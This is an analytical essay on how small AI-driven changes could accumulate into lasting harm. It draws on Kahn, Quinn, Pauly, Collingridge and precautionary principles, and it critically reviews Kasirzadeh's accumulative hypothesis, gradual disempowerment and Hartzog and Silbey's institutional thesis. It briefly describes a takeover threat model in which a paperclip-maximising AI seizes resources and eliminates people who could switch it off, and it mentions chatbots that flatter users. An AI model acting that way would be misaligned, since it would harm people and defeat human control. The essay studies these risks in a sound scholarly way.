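# Precaution against gradual AI risk: how small changes add up and how harm can be found early

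## How small changes can add up unnoticed

Incremental risk is the combined risk from many changes that are each minor and often beneficial. In the case of artificial intelligence (AI), an office might hand a task to a software system, drop a check, or have staff who give up a working habit. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes harms that build up this way through repeated use, without any one clearly harmful event. Researchers disagree about whether such effects can grow into large and lasting changes in institutions, and about whether that possibility justifies precaution, which is action to limit a serious possible harm before there is conclusive evidence of it. Both questions are older than AI, and most of the concepts in the debate come from economics, philosophy, fisheries science and environmental policy.

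### Thirty changes at one agency

In a hypothetical example, a public agency decides claims for housing benefit, and at first its staff check every claim. Over several years, the agency makes 30 changes, each of which hands another group of claims to an AI system. Each change saves money and reduces the share of claims that staff still check by 2% of its current level. Staff check 98% of claims after one change, about 96% after two, and about 55% after 30 (0.98 to the power 30).

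Suppose the AI system then goes down for a week. Only the staff who still check claims can decide them unaided, and the agency can cope only if they cover at least 60% of the original cases. They cover 60.3% after 25 changes and 59.1% after 26, so the 26th change leaves the agency unable to get through an outage, though nobody will find this out until one happens. A manager who looked at that change alone would see the smallest cut so far, because it removes about 1.2% of the original checks, whereas the first change removed 2%.

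Small effects can combine in three ways. They add up when each does the same amount of damage regardless of the earlier ones. If every change at the agency removed 2% of the original checks, 30 changes would leave 40%. Effects compound when the size of each depends on the ones before. The agency's cuts compound in a way that slows the loss, because each removes 2% of the checks that remain. Compounding can also speed up the loss. For example, staff who check fewer claims may lose practice, and the next hand-over then looks more sensible and goes further. Finally, effects can cross a threshold, a level beyond which a further small change has a large or lasting effect, such as the 60% that the agency needs in an outage. Effects that add up and effects that compound can both reach a threshold, and the pattern determines how soon they do.

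| How each change cuts the checks | Checks left after 30 changes | Change that takes the agency below 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the original total | 40% | 21st |
| 2% of what remains | 55% | 26th |
| A share of what remains that starts at 2% and grows by a twentieth each time | 26% | 17th |

Writers on AI sometimes confuse these forms. *Position* (2026), a paper that criticises training AI models on human preferences, warns that small nudges away from accuracy "compound across the population". Its example is a 1% bias in each interaction toward telling users what they want to hear. As described, that effect only adds up. A billion slightly slanted answers have a large total effect, but none of them makes the next one worse. The effect would compound if hearing slanted answers led people to ask for more of them, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

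A reviewer who considered the agency's changes one at a time would approve all 30. A rule against any change that removes more than 5% of the checks would stop none of them. A stricter limit would not solve the underlying problem, because the harm comes from the whole series. If the agency had cancelled change 26, change 27 would have taken it below 60% instead. How much harm change 5 does depends on how many more changes follow, and nobody who reviews change 5 has to estimate that. The savings, however, appear in this year's budget. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds the same imbalance in innovation generally. The benefits of innovation tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and to fall on everyone.

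The example is arithmetic and is not evidence about real agencies. It has a single fixed threshold, and no manager ever restores a check. If the agency could cope on 50%, it could still survive an outage after all 30 changes, and blocking them would have wasted public money.

### Kahn and the Ithaca railway

The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn named one version of the problem in his 1966 paper *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which was slow and uncomfortable but was the only reliable way into the town in all weather. People took the car, bus or plane when they could and the train only when they could not, so fares no longer covered the cost of the service. The railway closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters (Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*, 2016).

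Kahn traced the closure to a mismatch in the size of the decisions. Each traveller decided only how to make one trip, but the railway used the total of thousands of those trips to decide whether to run the train at all. Travellers could buy a ticket for a journey, but they had no way to pay for the assurance that the train would still be there next winter. Each choice to go by car therefore made closure slightly more likely, even though the person making it assumed that the train would carry on. Kahn proposed asking all the residents how much they would pledge each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledges exceeded what they actually spent on fares, the closure was to that extent a market failure.

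The process can also compound. A teaching summary of Kahn's essay describes how the rise of cars and planes made passenger railways unprofitable, so the railways struggled to attract capital and good managers. Their service got worse, which made driving and flying even more sensible. On this account, people might keep preferring cars even as the roads became congested, as long as the trains got worse faster.

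In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the ecologist William Odum (1982) applied the argument to the natural world. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the coastal marsh in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Nobody planned this loss. Landowners and local officials converted hundreds of small tracts one by one, and no higher authority ever considered whether the marsh as a whole should be converted. Odum described a similar process in the Florida Everglades, where people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time.

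Kahn showed that a hundred people can each choose sensibly and together bring about a result that, in his words, they would "not necessarily" have voted for. Neither his case nor Odum's offers much evidence that people would have voted against the result. Kahn believed that the pledges in Ithaca would have been high enough, but his only evidence was introspection. Odum thought that the public would "probably" have supported keeping the marshes, but no one had asked it. The diagnosis also does not show that somebody else should make the large decision. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal regulator of American airlines, and *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917‐2010*, by the economists Joskow and Noll, reports that he held throughout his career that policies meant to improve markets often made things worse. Odum wanted stronger environmental agencies at the top, but conceded in the same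 passage that such agencies get caught up in red tape and leave decisions to the lower levels by default.

### Quinn and the self-torturer

This result can happen without a lack of coordination. Kahn's travellers were many people who had no occasion to consult one another, but the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a single person with ample information who reaches the same result.

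The person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, controlled by a dial with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. He may first try every setting for as long as he likes. He finds that he cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings, although he can easily distinguish settings that are further apart, and the highest is excruciating. After that, he may turn the dial up by one each week and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back. Each week the bargain looks excellent, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million, and would gladly return all of it to go back to 0.

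Preferences are transitive when someone who prefers B to A, and C to B, also prefers C to A. The self-torturer's preferences are intransitive, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn did not think him foolish, because each preference in the chain seems reasonable. Quinn's remedy was to choose an acceptable stopping point before starting and then keep to it. At that point one more turn will look as attractive as every turn before, so the remedy conflicts with the usual theory of rational choice, which does not allow people to pass up something they would prefer, all things considered. Quinn thought the predicament common, writing that "Most of us are like him in one way or another" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013).

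*Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) argues that this set-up contains a contradiction. If setting 0 feels painless, and every setting feels exactly like the one before it, then setting 1,000 must feel painless too. Since setting 1,000 is supposed to be painful, at least one step must make a difference. The paper suggests that the difference is in how often the wearer feels discomfort. At setting 10, for example, the wearer might feel no discomfort 82% of the time and slight discomfort 18% of the time, compared with 81% and 19% at setting 11. A single comparison would not reveal so small a shift, but someone who tried the settings many times and recorded the results could find it.

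That leaves a version of the puzzle in which each step does make things slightly worse. Voorhoeve and Binmore explain it by a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky studied in experiments. People comparing two options tend to ignore the respects in which they are nearly alike and decide on the rest. For example, three job candidates might score 2 and 6, 3 and 4, and 4 and 2 for intelligence and experience. An employer ignores one-point gaps, and relies on intelligence when both gaps are larger than that. The employer will prefer the first candidate to the second, and the second to the third, because of their experience. But the first and third candidates differ by two points in intelligence, so the employer will prefer the third to the first. Tversky repeatedly led people in his experiments to make circular choices like these. At the agency, doing 98% of the checks looks much like doing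 100%, while the money saved is noticeable.

Voorhoeve and Binmore think that people who saw where the shortcut leads would revise their preferences. A rival chapter, *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), denies that it is irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose based on them. For incremental risk, this disagreement matters less than both sides' assumption that the self-torturer tries the whole dial first. He knows what setting 1,000 is like, so he can pick a sensible place to stop. The agency has had no such preview. It can copy Quinn's remedy and fix a minimum level of checks in advance, but if it doesn't know that the danger lies at 60%, it has to guess. A guess of 80% would give up most of the savings for no benefit.

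### Pauly and the shifting baseline

A person who wants to stop in time also has to remember where things began. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his profession used the fish stocks at the start of their careers as a baseline, the earlier state against which they measured change. Stocks had fallen further by the time the next generation started, but the newcomers treated the lower level as normal. Each generation therefore measured a modest decline, and the loss over a century went unrecorded. Pauly wanted scientists to use anecdotes about how plentiful fish had once been, because these old accounts preserved an earlier baseline than the data did.

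The agency could lose its baseline in the same way. Suppose it has three directors in succession, each of whom oversees ten changes. The first inherits all of the checks and leaves 82% of them in place. The share falls to 67% under the second director and 55% under the third. Each director sees a fall of about 18% from what they inherited, but none sees the total fall of 45%.

Pauly's one-page essay presents a view and doesn't measure how common the forgetting is. It also leaves open which baseline is right. It is easy to mistake an early state for a good one, and an agency that once checked every claim by hand may have been checking too many. The forgetting, at least, is easy to prevent, because an agency that kept its figures from the first year wouldn't need to rely on anecdotes.

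### Two definitions of precaution

The case for precaution is that if harm can build up in these ways, waiting for proof may mean waiting too long. Precaution has two standard formulations, both from environmental policy. Governments adopted the first in 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage, meaning damage that nobody can undo or that costs far more to undo than to avoid. In such cases, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective preventive measures.

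The second dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text they agreed on. Under that text, when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established the links between cause and effect. The proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of ...".

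The Wingspread text is more demanding than the Rio text. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also calls for action, whereas the Rio text only removes an excuse for delay. The largest difference is the burden of proof. Principle 15 does not assign that burden, so it leaves the usual arrangement in place. According to a handbook among the environmental-justice documents of CalEPA (2016), California's environmental agency, the public has typically had to prove that a substance or activity is dangerous, and those responsible for it have been presumed innocent until then. The Wingspread group wanted to reverse this so that, in SEHN's words, those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness" and answer for any damage.

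At the agency, an auditor who suspected that an outage could do serious damage could use the Rio text. She would have to show that the threat was plausible and propose an affordable measure, such as a minimum level of checks. The director could not then refuse just because nobody had proved the danger. Under the Wingspread text she could ask for more, because the director would have to show that the hand-over was safe before it went ahead.

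Wingspread places the burden of proof on the proponent of "an activity", but neither text settles whether that means a single change or a whole series, which matters a good deal for incremental risk. The director might take it to mean a single change. He could then meet the burden 30 times, each time with good evidence that losing another 2% of the remaining checks would do no harm. Shifting the burden of proof protects the agency only if somebody applies it to the series as a whole.

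### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting early to prevent a technology's harm is difficult because people must know about the harm while they can still change the technology. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people are seldom in this position. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

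Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they could not have foreseen the smog or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but so much else depended on cars that they had become very hard to change. The agency is in a similar position. At change 3 it could reverse course in a week, but it has no reason to. After change 28 an outage might give it a reason, but by then the experienced staff have left and the savings are in other departments' budgets.

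Collingridge thought nobody could predict a technology's effects in its early years, so he advised people to keep control by preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning ones whose mistakes come to light quickly, do little harm and are cheap to undo. Croy objects that keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and someone has to judge how much is worth spending. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out what it would cost to monitor it. The advice therefore needs some of the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. Croy thinks people can predict the effects of most technologies to a degree, and early enough to act.

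The record since 1980 supports that milder reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that history refutes the dilemma in its extreme form. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as through a known pollutant, and regulators can act on that. Dirty cars came first, and controls caught up later. Civil aviation and nuclear power became safe because their operators built in layers of backup. For pollution, however, the article counts catching up later as success only if the environment does not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

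It also lists the kinds of risk that people have managed badly, including risks that depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to an innovation and risks from technologies with broad, loosely defined capabilities. The agency's problem fits both descriptions. The danger depends on what managers and staff do once an AI system is available, and the same system can take over almost any job in the agency. Gradual change adds a difficulty that the 1908 example does not show. Collingridge wrote of a time when the consequences become apparent, but with 30 small steps and a shifting baseline, they may not become apparent until the outage.

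Some people think AI's small effects can add up to lasting damage. This view includes Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and the work of Jan Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment. Others think societies notice gradual change and correct it. People also disagree about what to do. Some argue for acting before harm is proved, and others argue against slowing the adoption of AI.

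## The view that AI's small effects can add up to lasting damage

Three recent accounts explain how small effects of AI could do lasting damage, and they predict different outcomes. Under the accumulative hypothesis, society keeps working while it grows weaker, until a shock arrives from which it cannot recover, much like the housing-benefit agency's problem with outages. Under the gradual disempowerment account, the damage can happen without a shock. An agency that no longer needs staff, in a state that no longer needs taxpayers, could run smoothly for decades while people lost their influence over it. The third account, which is about institutions such as courts and universities, predicts that the agency's staff would forget how to judge a claim and could no longer tell claimants why they had refused one. A remedy for one outcome may not prevent another. If the agency kept enough trained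 staff to survive an outage, claimants would still get paid that week, but they might have no more say than before in how the agency treats them.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most writers on existential risk from AI have imagined a sudden event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis. In Nick Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, a single superintelligent AI system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. This one might therefore seize the world's resources and eliminate the people who could stop it.

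Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, does not require such a machine. In it, many smaller disruptions build up, "collectively and gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Resilience here is the ability of economies, governments and other systems to absorb a shock and recover. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total may do irreversible harm. Her graph of the decline is a zigzag, because society partly recovers from some disruptions while becoming more fragile over time.

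The hypothesis connects social risks such as bias, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs to the risk of extinction, which researchers usually treat as a separate problem. Kasirzadeh cites an interview that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gave after he left Google. Hinton said his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not think were "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, social harms are one route to existential catastrophe, and people who work on either problem are partly working on both.

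She describes the route using systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a connected system affect one another. The route begins with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The effect then propagates to whatever depends on that model, much as the failure of one power station can spread through an electrical grid. Next, the effects compound. Other systems may build on the faulty output and enlarge the error, or a disturbance may feed back on itself, as when a government steps up surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. The last stage is a transition, in which the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

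A superintelligent machine could take the world through the same four stages, but Kasirzadeh thinks the pattern would look different. The paperclip system is a single source of disruption with access to everything, and it grows stronger with each success. In the accumulative case, many sources each affect only some parts of society. The danger comes from those local effects reinforcing one another until society can no longer correct itself.

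Researchers have documented these stages in power grids and financial markets. It is less clear that AI's social effects behave the same way. Engineers can measure the load on each line of a grid, so they can calculate which lines will fail when one goes down. Nobody has a comparable map of how distrust of the news, for example, would spread to the banking system. Kasirzadeh accepts that somebody still has to build such models and check them against historical data and experiments.

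### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called MISTER. It is set in 2040, when AI assistants help with most decisions and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. The name stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

Each letter describes a problem that has been growing for years. AI assistants feed people propaganda tailored to their prejudices, and convincing fakes are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use networks of them, called botnets, to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as authoritarian states do, so people censor themselves even when nobody is watching. Automation has eliminated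 nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new ones have not appeared in large numbers. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a bloc led by the United States and another centred on China.

The triggering event is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts cut off essential services, already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of fakes and propaganda have left people unwilling to trust one another or their governments, which makes order harder to restore. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

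The scenario shows how a shock could do more harm to a society already in trouble, but it illustrates small effects less well. The loss of 40% of jobs would itself be a crisis that any government would notice. Kasirzadeh also says that in a fragile society "a modest perturbation" could set off the collapse, but the attack in the scenario blacks out parts of three continents, which would do enormous damage to a healthy society too. To show that accumulation made the difference, the scenario would need a comparison in which the same attack strikes a society without the earlier damage, and that society recovers.

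Most of the five problems also develop in parallel in the story and interact mainly after the power fails, whereas under the hypothesis they should reinforce one another well before then. At the agency, one could say how much each change weakened the capacity to cope with an outage. Kasirzadeh's scenario has no equivalent measure, so a reader cannot tell whether society was close to its threshold in 2030 or 2039, or whether the attack alone would have been enough.

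### Two objections to the accumulative hypothesis

One objection is that humanity has survived and recovered from every past collapse of a civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation. Her example is COVID-19, which began as a regional health crisis and quickly disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but the world economy recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the harm would be permanent.

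A better reply is that a worldwide collapse might leave no unaffected neighbours to help. When earlier civilisations collapsed, people elsewhere could trade with the survivors or resettle the land. Defenders of the hypothesis would still have to explain why the survivors could not rebuild over several centuries, and Kasirzadeh's scenario ends before that question arises. She mentions a weaker version, which predicts a catastrophe without claiming that it would be existential. The objection does not apply to that version, and a recoverable catastrophe would still be well worth preventing.

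The other objection is that the hypothesis is too complex to use, because nobody could track how so many disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because the world works through such interactions and people can use a theory that includes them to decide what to monitor. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they find.

In her reply, Kasirzadeh treats realism and usefulness as the same thing, but a description can be realistic and still give an official nothing to measure. She leaves open how to set the thresholds, what signals would show that one was near, and how different feedback loops interact. She recommends computer simulations but has not run any. The objection is therefore a fair criticism of the hypothesis's current usefulness, but it does not show that the hypothesis is false.

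She concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be so, but this gives the accumulative hypothesis only modest support, because the decisive one, in which a superintelligent machine takes over the world, is also untested.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could disempower people without causing a collapse. The electricity could stay on and the economy could boom while people lost the ability to influence either. The argument begins with the question of why economies, cultures and states give people so much of what they want.

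Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters at least as much: these systems cannot run without people. A person can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to offer them because somebody wants her work. Even if nobody in the chain cares about her, the arrangement suits her as long as her work is worth paying for.

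On this view, AI differs from earlier machines because it could replace people in nearly every role at once. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. If AI systems could do both, people would have no higher task to move to. The societal systems that now serve people would lose their incentive to do so, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

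Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that could do without its people. That may explain why the danger is easy to overlook. It also makes the argument harder to support, because there is no direct evidence of what would happen and the case rests on partial comparisons in each domain.

### The economy, culture and the state without people

In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the economy depends on people as both workers and consumers. If firms replaced workers with AI, wages would shrink, and so would the consumer spending that guides what firms produce. Any firm that refused to replace its workers would lose business to competitors that did. Firms also pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for human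 staff, and they face few equivalent costs for AI. People who expect a machine to do a job have less reason to train for it, which makes replacing them look more sensible.

Wages could rise for a time even if this account is correct. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow early in the transition and then collapse before automation is complete. They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people might live comfortably on investments or state payments while having little influence over the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford necessities even though the world was very rich.

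The economic argument has a gap, because AI could replace workers without humanity as a whole losing control. If an AI company replaces all of its staff, its profits still go to shareholders, who are people. That would concentrate power in a few hands, which is a serious harm but a different one. Humanity loses control only if AI systems also decide how to spend and invest, on a scale too large and fast for their owners to supervise. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen because owners who delegate will outperform those who interfere. Their prediction is plausible, but it needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence that people will lose their jobs.

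The argument about culture is evolutionary. Ideas, customs and beliefs compete to spread, and until now they could spread only through people. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and talk to people about them. If they also became a large part of the audience, ideas could spread without doing people any good. AI could also produce and test new ideas much faster, leaving people less time to learn which ones to distrust.

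Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of how machines can keep a cultural pattern going. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those reports entered the data that companies used to train later models. A few lines of instruction can now make unrelated models imitate Sydney. However, the pattern first spread because people found it fascinating, so its spread still depended on people.

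States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments expanded schooling and voting rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing recruits. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft the laws and explain them.

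The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can use the money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. The comparison supports the direction of the effect they describe more than its strength, since Norway found oil after building a stable democracy and remained one. But Norway still needs its workers, so its example can't show whether a democracy would survive if the state needed almost nobody.

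### How losses spread from one domain to another

If the economy stopped serving people, voters might use the state to correct it, and if the state failed them, a free culture might produce a protest movement. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that these checks would work. One is that the economy, the state and culture can influence each other equally well for harmful purposes. For decades tobacco companies used their profits to shape legislation and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, and the more people they replaced, the more money they would have for lobbying.

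A remedy in one domain can also do harm in another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, so the economy keeps serving them. But they now depend on the government for their income, and it no longer depends on them for revenue, which shifts power from citizens to the government.

Existing welfare states offer a partial test of this step in the argument. Retired people in many countries do little paid work and live largely on payments from the state, but politicians still work hard to please them because they vote. This suggests that elections can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes have never been pensioners' only protection, because the state still needs everybody else, including the officials who pay the pensions and the soldiers who would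 have to enforce a decision to cancel elections.

Finally, AI appeals to companies that want lower costs, armies that fear their rivals, and lonely people who want someone to talk to, so no part of society is likely to stay unaffected and help the others recover. None of these choices requires a plot by people or machines, just as the closure of Kahn's railway didn't. The process could also become irreversible without any dramatic event, because people who wanted to change course would need economic and political power they had already lost.

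Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping AI's small effects from adding up to lasting damage. Critics reply that their account leaves out much of the resistance people would put up along the way.

### Hartzog and Silbey on institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2026), two law professors at Boston University, expect a different kind of damage. They call AI "a death sentence for civic institutions" in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, a paper they posted in December 2025. They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as law, medicine or journalism. Organisations such as courts, hospitals and newspapers put those norms into practice. They argue that an institution lasts because people inside and outside it accept its rules as legitimate, and because those rules can change when circumstances do.

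They argue that AI harms courts and universities through ordinary use, when it works as its designers intended. Their argument does not depend on bad people turning AI against these institutions, although they think that some already have. They attribute the harm to AI's affordances, the kinds of use that an object's design invites. A coffee mug invites people to lift it and drink. AI, they say, invites people to hand over tasks, accept automatic decisions and do without one another.

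On expertise, Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution loses whether an AI system's answers are good or bad. If they are good, staff stop practising the skill themselves, and experienced employees no longer pass on what they know to their replacements. If they are bad, somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. But a similar dilemma applies to any help that people rely on. A junior doctor who consults a senior colleague also gets less practice when the advice is right, and has to deal with the consequences when it is wrong. Hospitals encourage this because the benefits usually outweigh the drawbacks. We can conclude from the argument that AI has two kinds of drawback, but not how large they are.

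AI systems now produce original results in mathematics and science, contrary to Hartzog and Silbey's related claim that AI "can only look backwards" and so cannot supply the original ideas that keep an institution up to date. The loss of human skill may still matter, but anyone arguing that it does needs a different reason.

The charge that AI short-circuits decisions is stronger, because it would apply even to a very capable system. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who receives a bill for $100,000 in unpaid tax. When she objects, officials tell her that an AI system found the debt, that they do not know exactly how, and that the system is free of bias and error. Even if the bill is correct, it could still be an arbitrary use of power, because she cannot contest reasons she does not have and no one can predict whether the system would treat a similar person the same way.

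Institutions also need people who will refuse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning that American missiles were coming, judged it false, and did not report it as an attack. Hartzog and Silbey argue that an AI system would have nothing at stake in such a moment and no standing to challenge its superiors. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about losing officials who can say no, but Hartzog and Silbey value such people chiefly because disagreement is how an institution learns that a rule has stopped working.

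Their last charge is that AI isolates people. A system that flatters its users and adapts to their preferences gives them less practice dealing with colleagues who disagree. Staff who ask a machine their questions also have fewer reasons to talk to each other, and over time they lose the shared purpose that makes them follow their profession's rules when nobody is checking. This is the least developed of the charges, since the same tools could free staff from paperwork and give them more time together. Researchers would need to measure which of these happens.

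Hartzog and Silbey say that an institution's adoption of AI "immediately gives that institution a half-life", but they give no rate of decay, so the phrase could describe a university that fails in ten years or one that lasts for several centuries. By comparison, the housing-benefit agency's checks have a half-life of about 34 changes.

### The published objections to the institutional thesis

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. His abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, observes that they describe courts and universities as they ought to be, while real ones are often slow, costly and unfair. The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, reports Perlman's example of a person who cannot afford a lawyer. For that person, the alternative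 to imperfect help from AI is no help at all, so it does not matter that a good lawyer would do better.

Perlman's objection is another form of the baseline problem. Pauly worried that people would measure decline from a state that was already poor, while Perlman objects that Hartzog and Silbey measure it from a state that never existed. They acknowledge that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but they do not subtract those existing failures from the damage they attribute to AI. Perlman's objection shows that the size of the harm, and sometimes whether there is any, depends on a comparison they have not made, but it does not show that AI is harmless.

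Horwitz has more sympathy for the thesis. He thinks AI's effect on the loyalties and rules that hold an institution together matters more than whether it improves the institution's output. But he observes that these loyalties and rules were weakening long before AI, citing the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters revolted against the editor of a separate section and the publisher gave way. He compares AI to fuel on a house that was already burning. If so, an institution that gave up AI would still have most of its original problems. Hartzog and Silbey partly concede this, saying that removing AI would not necessarily repair institutions.

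Other readers have asked which kinds of AI the thesis covers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praised the paper but wanted the word "generative" in its title, because he took the critique to apply to current approaches rather than to every possible AI system. Hartzog and Silbey also limit their claim to current designs, but they explicitly include facial recognition and automated decision systems. Some of their best examples, such as an insurer's software that rejects medical bills, do not depend on generated text.

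The researchers Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, whom Hartzog and Silbey quote, object that public bodies can use AI safely if a named person remains accountable for each decision, staff can verify that the system works, and managers keep it away from tasks where it would damage the body's legitimacy. They think AI could then make a bureaucracy more transparent. Hartzog and Silbey answer that such safeguards rarely last under pressure to save money and finish quickly.

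That answer is realistic, and it changes the argument. If safeguards fail because managers are short of time and money, the harm comes from those pressures as well as from the technology, and an institution that resisted the pressures could avoid much of it. Hartzog and Silbey deny this and argue that AI weakens institutions "even in its most optimal deployments", but their evidence is mostly about poor deployments. Their own views on remedies may be more moderate. *Lawfare*'s summary of its conversation with the pair, *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026), lists among the topics the tension between a sweeping diagnosis and fairly incremental prescriptions, and the case for tools built for a particular institution. If a court could safely use a tool designed for courts, the thesis would become a narrower warning about general-purpose AI.

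### Evidence that would count against each account

Two of the three accounts are in tension. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people because it does most work better, so that organisations that keep people lose out. Hartzog and Silbey expect organisations that rely on AI to become rigid and lose public trust. If that happened quickly, organisations that kept people might do better, and the pressure to replace people would ease. Both accounts could still be right about different fields or different periods. For example, a company might gain from AI for years before it noticed how much its staff had forgotten.

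They also differ in how soon anyone could prove them wrong. Hartzog and Silbey make the boldest claim, that ordinary use of AI harms institutions, so researchers can test it now by comparing similar courts or universities that use AI to different degrees. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is harder to test, because a society that has not collapsed may simply not have faced a large enough shock yet. Smaller shocks can still provide some evidence. If places that depend heavily on AI recover from cyberattacks and outages as quickly as they used to, their resilience is probably not declining.

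Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These track how much people do, which is not quite the same as how much influence they have. A government could use AI for nearly all its paperwork and still do what voters asked. A more telling test would be whether citizens could still remove a government they disliked if the state drew most of its revenue from AI companies.

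| Account | How the damage builds | Where it ends | Triggering event needed? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Many AI disruptions interact and weaken society's ability to recover | Sudden collapse that nobody can reverse | Yes | Places that rely heavily on AI recover from shocks as well as before, or disruptions stay local |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI replaces people, so economies, cultures and states no longer need to serve them | Permanent loss of human influence, possibly amid great wealth | No | People keep control of firms and governments that no longer depend on their work |
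| Hartzog and Silbey | Ordinary use erodes expertise, hides the reasons for decisions and isolates people | Institutions that cannot adapt, lose legitimacy and fail | No | Institutions that use AI heavily keep their skills, reasons and public trust as well as similar ones that do not |

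## The view that societies notice and correct gradual change

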